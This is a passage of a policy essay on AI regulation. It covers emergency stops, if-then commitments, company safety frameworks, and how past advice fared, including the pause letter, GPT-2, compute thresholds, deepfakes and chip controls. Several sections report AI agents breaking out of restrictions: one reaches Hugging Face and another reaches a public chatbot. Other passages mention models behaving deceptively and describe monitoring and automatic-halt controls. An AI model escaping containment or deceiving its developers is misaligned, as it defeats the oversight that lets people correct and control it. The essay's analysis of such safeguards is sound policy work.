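The order was easy to impose and to lift. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. One department could therefore act within days and reverse the decision within weeks. That is useful in an emergency, but it also meant that nobody outside the department could predict what would happen next.

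The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the administration begin fixing the process by executive action, but warns that the next administration could undo such measures just as easily, so it also calls for a solution that would bind later governments. Some policies work only because people expect them to last, a drawback of reversibility that the two-year example leaves out. A developer won't build a serious testing team for a rule that may be gone next year, and a foreign government won't rely on a promise that one official can withdraw.

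A legislature can get much of both stability and flexibility by making the procedure hard to change and the individual decisions easy to change. The Center for American Progress proposes something close to this for emergency stops: a temporary power to restrict a model, mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to override the decision. A law could also end each stop after, say, 14 days unless officials publish reasons for continuing. Under such a law, Commerce could still have acted on the evening of 12 June. Anthropic would have known what it had to show and by when, and its customers would have known when to expect the next decision. The government would have lost some bargaining power over the company, which may be why officials would resist the idea.

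## Rules that change when stated evidence arrives

A legislature that can revise its rule may still fail to notice when it should, or may keep the rule "under review" for years without changing it. It can instead state in advance what evidence will lead it to tighten or loosen the rule. The idea has support from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Bommasani's group, which wants strong evidence before costly rules, also asked for a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to possible policy responses. Transformer points out that the proposal closely resembles promises AI companies had already begun to make.

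### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed an early version of the idea, Assumption-Based Planning, to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. Planners look in a written plan for load-bearing assumptions, which would make the plan fail if they were wrong, and then identify which of these could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts, which are events or trends that would show it failing. They also choose shaping actions, which make it less likely to fail, and hedging actions, which they can fall back on if it does.

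The testing-and-disclosure rule in the invented example has at least two vulnerable assumptions: that the tests find most dangerous abilities, and that somebody responds to the results before serious harm occurs. A good signpost for the second is the time between a worrying disclosure and the first response. If the first few disclosures each went unanswered for six months, the rule would not be working as planned, even if every developer complied. As a shaping action, the legislature could require an agency to answer each disclosure within a month. As a hedging action, it could draft licensing regulations and train people to judge applications before licensing is needed.

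A signpost only tells planners to look again. It doesn't oblige anyone to act, and if-then commitments try to add that obligation.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An AI developer making such a commitment promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model has a stated capability, and to delay release or further development until they are ready.

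In Karnofsky's main example, the "tripwire" capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model may offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

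The test is harder to write than the promise. Ideally, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model and count how many produced a weapon, but nobody should run that experiment. They can approximate it with a harmless germ that presents similar difficulties. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat service, to learn where novices most need help. Most tests in 2024 were much simpler, mainly checking whether a model could answer questions about biology or chemistry. A model that does badly on those probably can't replace an expert adviser, but even a model that does well may be far from replacing one. Karnofsky therefore proposes starting the safeguards when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has clearly demonstrated it.

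These commitments can appeal to people with opposite forecasts. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect strong safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than the tests. But they may disagree about an ambiguous result, so a law needs to set a deadline and name who decides, as well as specify the capability, the test and the response.

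### A complete trigger

The table gives two triggers for a legislature that has started with the testing rule. As before, everything in it is invented.

| Part | Trigger that tightens the rule | Trigger that loosens the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model gives untrained people real help with building a biological weapon | No available model gives such help |
| Test | Each year, government testers set 200 volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the hardest steps. Half of them use the most capable model, with its safeguards off. The trigger fires if at least 30 of those 100 finish and no more than 10 of the others do | The trial fails to reach that mark two years in a row, and an outside team confirms that the testers tried hard to make the model succeed |
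| Response | Developers need a licence before releasing a frontier model | The testing-and-disclosure duty ends |
| Deadline | 30 days after the result | 90 days after the second result |
| Who decides | The head of the testing institute certifies the result. The minister may postpone the response once, for 30 days, and must publish the reasons | The head of the institute certifies the result. The legislature may vote to keep the duty |

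The loosening trigger ends the rule because of evidence, whereas a sunset clause ends it on a set date. If nobody runs the trial one year, that year doesn't count towards loosening. Otherwise a government that disliked the rule could end it by cutting the testers' budget.

The earlier figures show how strong the evidence has to be. Suppose the legislature starts with a 30 percent chance of fast progress, or odds of 3 to 7. The licence becomes the better option above 62.5 percent, or odds of 5 to 3. A test result multiplies the odds by how likely it is in a fast future divided by how likely it is in a slow one, so a result that justifies the licence must be at least

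(5/3) ÷ (3/7) ≈ 3.9

times as likely if progress is fast. Ending the testing rule requires odds below 1 to 10, so that evidence must be at least 4.3 times as likely if progress is slow.

Suppose the yearly trial reaches its mark 60 percent of the time in a fast future and 10 percent of the time, as a false alarm, in a slow one. If it reaches the mark in the first year, the chance of fast progress rises to 72 percent, which is enough for a licence. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 16 percent, and testing is still the best option. A second year below the mark lowers the chance to about 8 percent, just under the 9 percent at which the legislature should drop the rule. This assumes the two results are independent. If the same flaw in the trial hid the ability both times, the second result would add very little, which is why the table requires an outside team. A cautious legislature might wait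 for a third year.

This trigger helps much less than perfect knowledge would. In the two-year example, learning the speed of progress for certain cut the testing rule's expected loss from 18.5 to 14.5, while this trial alone cuts it only to about 18. A better trial would probably improve the policy more than a better-drafted response would.

### Company thresholds since 2023

AI companies have been trying rules of this kind on themselves since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. The early policies differed in how firmly they tied a threshold to a response. OpenAI's first framework allowed the company to release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and to develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic matched each level of capability to a set of safeguards and promised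 to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed thresholds and possible safeguards, but left the company to match them case by case. If a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", so it had not committed to pausing.

In May 2025, Anthropic took its promised action by applying its third level of safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, according to EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*. These included measures to stop people using the model to build weapons and tighter security for its weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule that out. Acting on that basis makes sense because failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The drawback is that the company also decides when it has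 ruled something out.

That same month, Anthropic changed which insider threats the ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The policy was then on its fourth version in 20 months, and an earlier revision had replaced its thresholds with more qualitative ones. Some revision is healthy, since people writing in 2023 were sure to get things wrong. But a standard doesn't constrain a company tightly if the company can amend it just as it has to comply.

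Mengesha notes that Anthropic may also lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. This is understandable, because holding back alone may protect nobody. However, a competitor's behaviour doesn't show whether Anthropic's model is safe. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, says the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and that a "Critical" model needs such safeguards during development too. The earlier version used a score to decide whether development could continue. That score already took safeguards into account, so the practical difference may be small, but "sufficiently minimized" leaves more to judgement. The framework is clear about who decides. An internal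 Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership, which also wants to release the model, approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, imposed its strictest security, and kept many Astra workloads paused until it could move them to safer systems. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted before it was sure of the rating, which it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

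The framework had done less to prevent the Hugging Face breach that summer. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged to reporters that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A safeguard that depends on a capability estimate fails when the estimate is too low. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

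The August announcement also contained an unusually complete trigger, with all five parts. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

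### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks that summer and put its largest planned run on hold. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. An agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). On 28 September the company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour.

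The pause is good evidence that a leading company will stop expensive work when something alarming happens. It is weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because an incident prompted it, not a capability threshold that OpenAI had written down beforehand. The condition for ending the pause was also vague. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It gave no test or date, so outsiders could not check on 1 October whether the company had met the condition.

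The rules that followed were more specific. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, but the company called that an aspiration. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set rules for each stage from training to release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The company also now has a response written in advance for an event like the one that forced it to improvise a pause in September. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*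 (2026), a Japanese news report. Staff can also order a halt that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds.

These rules bind only OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI has since called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under the plan described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would loosen as confidence in safety grew, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each step. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass it, so it is still some way from a usable trigger.

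### Trip wires and drift

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise against "trip wires" that automatically set off a policy response. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance when models reach them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI systems have passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues would instead use such indicators to organise regular assessments.

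The same review also recommends explicit triggers that would start a reassessment without committing anyone to a response. One example is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. That example shows how hard thresholds are to specify, because the result depends on what is counted. According to Google DeepMind's October figures on its own coding, AI wrote more than half of the code but made about 12 percent of the changes without help. Both figures cover only coding, which is one part of research.

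The case for committing in advance is that people's judgement tends to shift over time. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that people in 2020 might have promised to pause development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The post concludes that companies should now pause as though they had made that promise.

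RAND's analysts could reply that the 2020 trigger would have been a bad one. Perhaps people learned that deception in a test was less dangerous than it would have sounded in 2020, or just got used to it. Nobody had to say which, because no one had committed to acting on the trigger. That seems the best reason to write triggers down. A government can still decide that a written trigger was wrong, but it then has to explain why it is ignoring it.

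Mengesha gives reasons to expect drift. Companies resist written triggers because vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and competitors. A trigger that fires wrongly also loses credibility, and people then press for a looser one. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a disaster. When nobody knew the threshold for disaster, contributions collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate, because each doubted that the others would pay. An agreed trigger might therefore help even if it is slightly misplaced, because each developer would know what the others will do.

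A legislature can take both arguments seriously by making the response the default and giving a named person a limited power to stop it. Under the invented trigger, the minister can postpone the licence for only 30 days, after which it takes effect unless the legislature changes the law. The minister has a reason to check because, when the trigger fires, there is still a 28 percent chance that progress is slow and the licence is unnecessary. Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act on their own declared triggers.

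How automatic a response should be depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and how easily people can recognise the event. OpenAI can let a machine stop a training job that has reached the internet, because the event is fairly clear and a mistaken stop wastes only some computing time. Licensing a whole industry by mistake would do far more harm, and a laboratory trial with volunteers is much easier to misread, so it is worth having someone check the result first.

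## How past advice fared when it called for restrictions

When a rule specifies in writing what evidence would trigger it, anyone can check later whether that evidence appeared. Most past advice to restrict AI had no such trigger, so learning from it requires working out what the advisers claimed and whether they had good reason to claim it at the time.

### Judging old advice

Decision analysts distinguish how good a decision was from how well it turned out. Someone who drives home drunk and arrives safely still made a bad decision. In the invented example, testing has the lowest expected loss when the chance of fast progress is 30 percent. But passing no rule will do better if progress turns out to be slow, as it will 70 percent of the time, and a licence will do better if it turns out to be fast. Somebody with hindsight can therefore always call testing a mistake, even though it was the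 right advice on those odds.

A fairer way to judge past advice is to start from its factual premises, in the words people used then. A critic can ask whether the evidence of the time supported each premise and whether the premise later proved true. The exact words matter. People often recall that OpenAI called its language model GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but that phrase does not appear in the company's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications", called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

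A vague warning that something "could" happen is consistent with nearly any outcome, so it deserves little credit even when the thing happens. A warning may also prevent the harm it describes, so the absence of harm doesn't always prove it wrong. But the same defence is available after a false alarm, so anyone who uses it should have to name something that people did differently because of the warning.

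When nobody follows a piece of advice, there is no outcome to judge, and only the premises are left.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and by early May 27,565 people had signed its letter. They wanted labs and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. No lab did. A year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. (Aguirre co-founded the institute.)

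The letter's description of the problem has held up well. It described labs in an "out-of-control race", and investment has grown enormously since. It also claimed that nobody could reliably control the most advanced systems. The public evidence for this was fairly thin in 2023, mostly theory and some odd chatbot behaviour, but it was much stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

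The assumptions about the remedy were weaker. The pause was supposed to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", but nobody had a way to verify it. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched an AI company that year. The protocols were supposed to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but six months would almost certainly not have been enough to achieve that. More than three years later, METR's reviewers still found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

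The letter also did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, explains that the organisers meant models "larger than GPT-4". Size is easier to check, but a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one if its developers use better methods. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so the lab that most people had in mind might have joined the pause without changing its plans much.

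The letter may have done some good anyway. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged six months later that the organisers had failed to get a pause, but that the debate had deepened public unease about AI and made it more normal to voice. Aguirre points to regulation in the year after the letter, including a US executive order and the EU's AI Act. But the letter deserves little credit for the Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.

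The signatories were mostly right about the danger but had little basis for thinking that their remedy would work. The best reply is that nobody will build the means to pause until somebody asks for a pause. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development, and promised research into the systems that a credible pause would need. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) responds that people already know roughly what such a system would require, and that the difficulty is getting rival states to join when each gains by defecting and nobody can enforce the agreement against a large government. OpenAI's pause that September does not settle the disagreement, because only one company stopped.

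### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI published only a version less than a tenth that size.

The decision rested on two claims. The first was that people could use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. The second was that withholding it would initially limit who could reproduce it, giving researchers time to discuss what to do. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already build their own copy.

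In May OpenAI moved to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. Partners did report findings, including researchers at Cornell University, who asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten.

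| Version of GPT-2 | Average credibility score |
|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 |
| 774 million parameters | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.91 |

The last step of the release added little, so OpenAI was more willing to take it. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, published with the full model that November, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam but had found no one doing it. The technical report on the release process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), also concluded that the threat from unskilled attackers was less immediate than OpenAI had thought.

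By then the delay offered very little protection. CSET recounts that several researchers had reproduced the model in whole or in part. One of them, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy in open defiance of OpenAI but kept it private after talking to the company. Others had released larger models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway so the field would have one complete example of a staged release to learn from.

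Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the 2019 list of misuses in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that all of them had happened, but mostly years later, with much better systems, and with less serious effects than he had feared. The list also missed what was probably the most disruptive use, publishing low-grade text to earn money online. Clark thinks the OpenAI team imagined misuse by organisations as skilled as itself, whereas large-scale misuse had to wait for tools that anyone could operate. He also suspects that withholding the model made others keener to copy it. The cost of training such a model fell from about $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024, so no restriction could have lasted.

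OpenAI was right about misuse but wrong about its timing. Its reasoning was better than its forecast, because it stated its doubts, chose a measure it could undo, and kept looking for evidence. Its main fault, as Clark accepts, was that it had experimental evidence for only one of the misuses it feared, fake news.

People who were at OpenAI for the release of GPT-2 still disagree with the company about its lesson. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described the company's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and traced it to an old belief that artificial general intelligence would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, rejected this account, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He argued that the release was gradual, that many security experts had thanked the company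 for it, and that none of it depended on a sudden jump. He also feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the history, since it discusses spam and fake news at length and never mentions a sudden jump.

Outsiders were divided in 2019 too. CSET recalls that many machine-learning researchers saw the delay as a bid for publicity, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms. Oren Etzioni, whose institute staged the release of a similar model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The engineer Chip Huyen thought the delay achieved little because the work was easy to copy, but she thought it might set a precedent.

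Companies were slow to follow the precedent. For several years, they mostly added safeguards and then released their models, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Holding back part of a release also works only if the weights stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

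In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, this time with strong evidence. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test using vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, whereas its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Two months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*). Companies now also stage access for their own staff. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended internal use of a long-running model after failures that its tests had missed, wrote new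 tests based on those failures, and restored limited access.

### Compute thresholds

Like the pause letter, rules that cover only the most powerful models need a definition of "powerful". The US and the EU both based theirs on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

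Both thresholds rested on the claim that more computation in training makes a model more capable and therefore more dangerous. The evidence that it makes a model more capable was good, since scaling laws had held for years. Computation is also practical to use because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The thresholds fitted the industry well in 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the European threshold covered the best models of the day and the American one was meant for their successors.

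Better methods then weakened the link. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. Three years contain four and a half such periods. At that rate, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in October 2023 would take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2<sup>4.5</sup> ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>

in October 2026, which is less than half of the European threshold.

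A real case came much sooner, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a third of the European figure. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming.

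Reasoning models cause a second problem because they do better when they compute for longer before answering, and a count of training operations leaves out everything that happens after training. Two customers can get quite different abilities from the same model by paying for different amounts of computation.

The American threshold ended for an unrelated reason when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and the day DeepSeek released R1. The administration's June 2026 order instead directs agencies, according to the Internet Governance Project, to develop a classified benchmarking process that will determine which models count as "covered frontier models". This measures ability directly, but developers and the public can't examine a classified test. California kept a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in SB 53 and counts fine-tuning and other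 later changes towards it. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the Act's threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model isn't one.

The thresholds were a sensible way to decide which developers to question, and they remain useful for that, but within about 15 months they had failed as a way to separate dangerous models from safe ones. Casper and colleagues defended them by arguing that a mistake would only mean some unnecessary paperwork. That is true when a harmless model falls above the threshold, but R1 was very capable and fell below it.

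A better defence of compute thresholds is that new abilities usually appear first in the models that take the most computation to train. A government that watches those models gets some warning before the abilities spread to models that need less. Officials who want early warning should raise the threshold as the frontier advances, while those who want to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability should lower it as methods improve. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and a legislature that hasn't chosen between them can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

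### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term global risk and warned that AI was amplifying it. That month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Many people expected a flood of deepfakes, which are images, audio or video generated or altered by AI to imitate real people. The Federal Communications Commission soon ruled that existing robocall law covered AI-generated voices. By November, about 20 US states had laws on election deepfakes.

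The warnings were based on two assumptions: that fakes had become very cheap, and that cheaper fakes would mean much more deception. The first was correct. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the Biden recording in 20 minutes for $1.

The second did not hold up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, found that about half of the 78 cases were not deceptive. Somebody could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI, for example with ordinary editing or a false caption. PolitiFact notes that the Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The security expert Bruce Schneier told its reporters that AI had not driven two of the biggest falsehoods before the American election, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. Making misleading material cheaper to produce changes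 little if people who want to mislead voters already have plenty of it.

These counts have limits. The result matched Kapoor and Narayanan's own prediction that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster. A list of known cases leaves out fakes that circulated in private messages, and counting fakes doesn't measure how many people believed them. But *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of a database of political deepfakes, supports the general picture. It found that deceptive deepfakes were only a fraction of the total, even during election periods.

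The warnings may have worked in part. AI companies did act differently, which probably stopped some fakes. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. But such measures can't be the main reason there were so few fakes, because anyone could download an image generator that didn't refuse these requests.

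The most serious disagreement is about what counts as harm. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the database, told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and entrenching false impressions of candidates. A picture can do that even if everybody knows it is fake. This harm is different from the widespread deception that some people wrongly predicted for 2024, and a law against deceptive fakes would mostly miss it. The tools of late 2026 are far better than those of 2024, so the old counts are weak evidence about how convincing the next fakes will be. They are better evidence that the supply of fakes did not limit deception.

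### Chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The policy relied on three claims: that leading AI models need very large numbers of advanced chips, that China could not soon make its own or buy them elsewhere, and that a shortage would therefore hold back Chinese AI, including military uses.

The first version of the rule covered only chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used in AI, slowed the data exchange and legally sold the altered versions to China. The department closed this gap in October 2023, but DeepSeek already had its chips by then. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, one of the altered models.

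American policy has since tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It let sales resume that summer. In December it announced that it would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Nobody has therefore seen what a consistently strict policy would do.

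In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and analysts disagree about how much the export controls contributed to the gap. Supporters think there might be no gap without them. They can quote DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The supply of chips also limits how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers a company can serve, and comparisons of the best models don't measure either. Critics answer that a lead of a few months is a poor result for four years of controls, and that the controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own chips and use computation more efficiently.

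A rough calculation shows why the gap can't settle the argument. Suppose a Chinese developer has a quarter of its American rival's computing power and gets no more. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the Chinese developer should reach the same ability about 16 months later. The actual gap is much shorter, and there are at least three possible explanations. Chinese developers may have more computing power than the rules intend, through smuggling, stockpiles or data centres abroad. They may learn quickly from American models, for instance by training on their answers. Or they may be better at saving computation. Stricter enforcement would address the first and closer control of access to American models the second, but neither would address the third.

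The verdict on the controls also depends on their goal. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, call them a "modest intervention" of a kind that countries routinely use to protect a technological lead. They consider the controls far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach, because anyone can use an open-weight model or pay for access to an American one. That seems right. The controls have not stopped China from producing models near the frontier, and they were never a good way to stop an individual criminal. But they have probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, and a supporter who cared mainly about military use in a long conflict could reasonably think that this justified them.

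### Which restrictions could be corrected

All these restrictions relied on a premise that later looked weaker, and most of them came with somebody who had the power to respond.

| Restriction | Who could correct it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding GPT-2 | OpenAI | It released the full model after nine months |
| US compute threshold | The Commerce Department, which the order told to keep the definition up to date | The president revoked the whole order after 15 months |
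| EU compute threshold | The European Commission, by changing the number or designating a single model | The duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| State laws on election deepfakes | State legislatures and the courts | A federal judge blocked most of one Californian law in October 2024 and struck it down in 2025 |
| Chip controls | The Commerce Department | It closed the first gap after a year, and the government has both tightened and loosened the rules since |

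Being able to change a restriction seldom ensured that changes followed the evidence. OpenAI released GPT-2 partly because of what it had learned, and the Commerce Department changed its chip rule because Nvidia had found a way round it. But the American compute threshold ended with a change of president, and the Californian law was struck down because it restricted speech, not because deepfakes had turned out to matter less than legislators feared. The pause letter called for a pause of "at least" six months but gave no clear test for ending it.

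Clark now doubts that governments ever give powers back. He calls policy a "ratchet" and argues that the power people give a government today is the least it will have in future, which has made him wary of licences. The history of encryption partly supports him. The US government treated encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export for decades before court rulings and executive action undid most of the controls. Biden's order, which lasted only 15 months, is a counterexample. But an executive order is easy to revoke, and Clark's argument is stronger against a new agency with its own staff and budget.

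Advocates can also lose credibility by giving a mistaken warning, and repealing the rules won't restore it. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argues that AI safety advocates pushed for binding rules before the dangers were visible. The rules imposed burdens at once and offered benefits only later, which helped to unite their opponents. Advocates usually hedged what they said about AI and biological weapons, but some decision-makers came to see the risk as more urgent than the evidence justified. When tests then suggested that current models gave limited help with such weapons, the people who had stressed the risk lost credibility. Leicht accepts that the argument fails if AI might become dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents first as a warning.

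Leicht published the article in December 2024. Less than six months later, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out such help.

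## How past advice fared when it said to wait, monitor or build capacity

Leicht criticized people who asked for binding rules too early. Other advisers in those years told governments to wait, monitor, or hire some experts first. Such advice tends to escape scrutiny because when a government waits and harm follows, people mostly blame whoever caused the harm. But its factual premises deserve the same test as those behind calls for restriction.

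### Monitoring open-weight models

The NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict the ones then available (NTIA 2024). It had also considered restricting the weights, and accepting or promoting openness. Its main premise was that there was too little evidence about marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Restricting the weights would also have made the evidence harder to collect, since fewer outsiders could have studied the models.

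NTIA described a monitoring system in which officials would keep at least one leading indicator for every risk, including unlikely ones, with a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. One good indicator was what closed models could already do, because open-weight models would probably catch up. NTIA called the time before they did the "policymaking runway". A restriction works best during this period, before anyone can download a model with the ability in question.

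The advice also assumed that the government would build the capacity to do all this before it was needed. NTIA acknowledged that the capacity did not yet exist, and that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after models with the dangerous ability had arrived.

The government has since built part of the system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency like NTIA, tests open-weight models. It judged one from the Chinese company Zhipu to be the most capable at hacking of any released so far. But NTIA had also counted on evidence from reports that developers had to send the government under President Biden's executive order. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order less than six months after NTIA gave its advice. Nobody seems to have published the list of risks, thresholds and responses.

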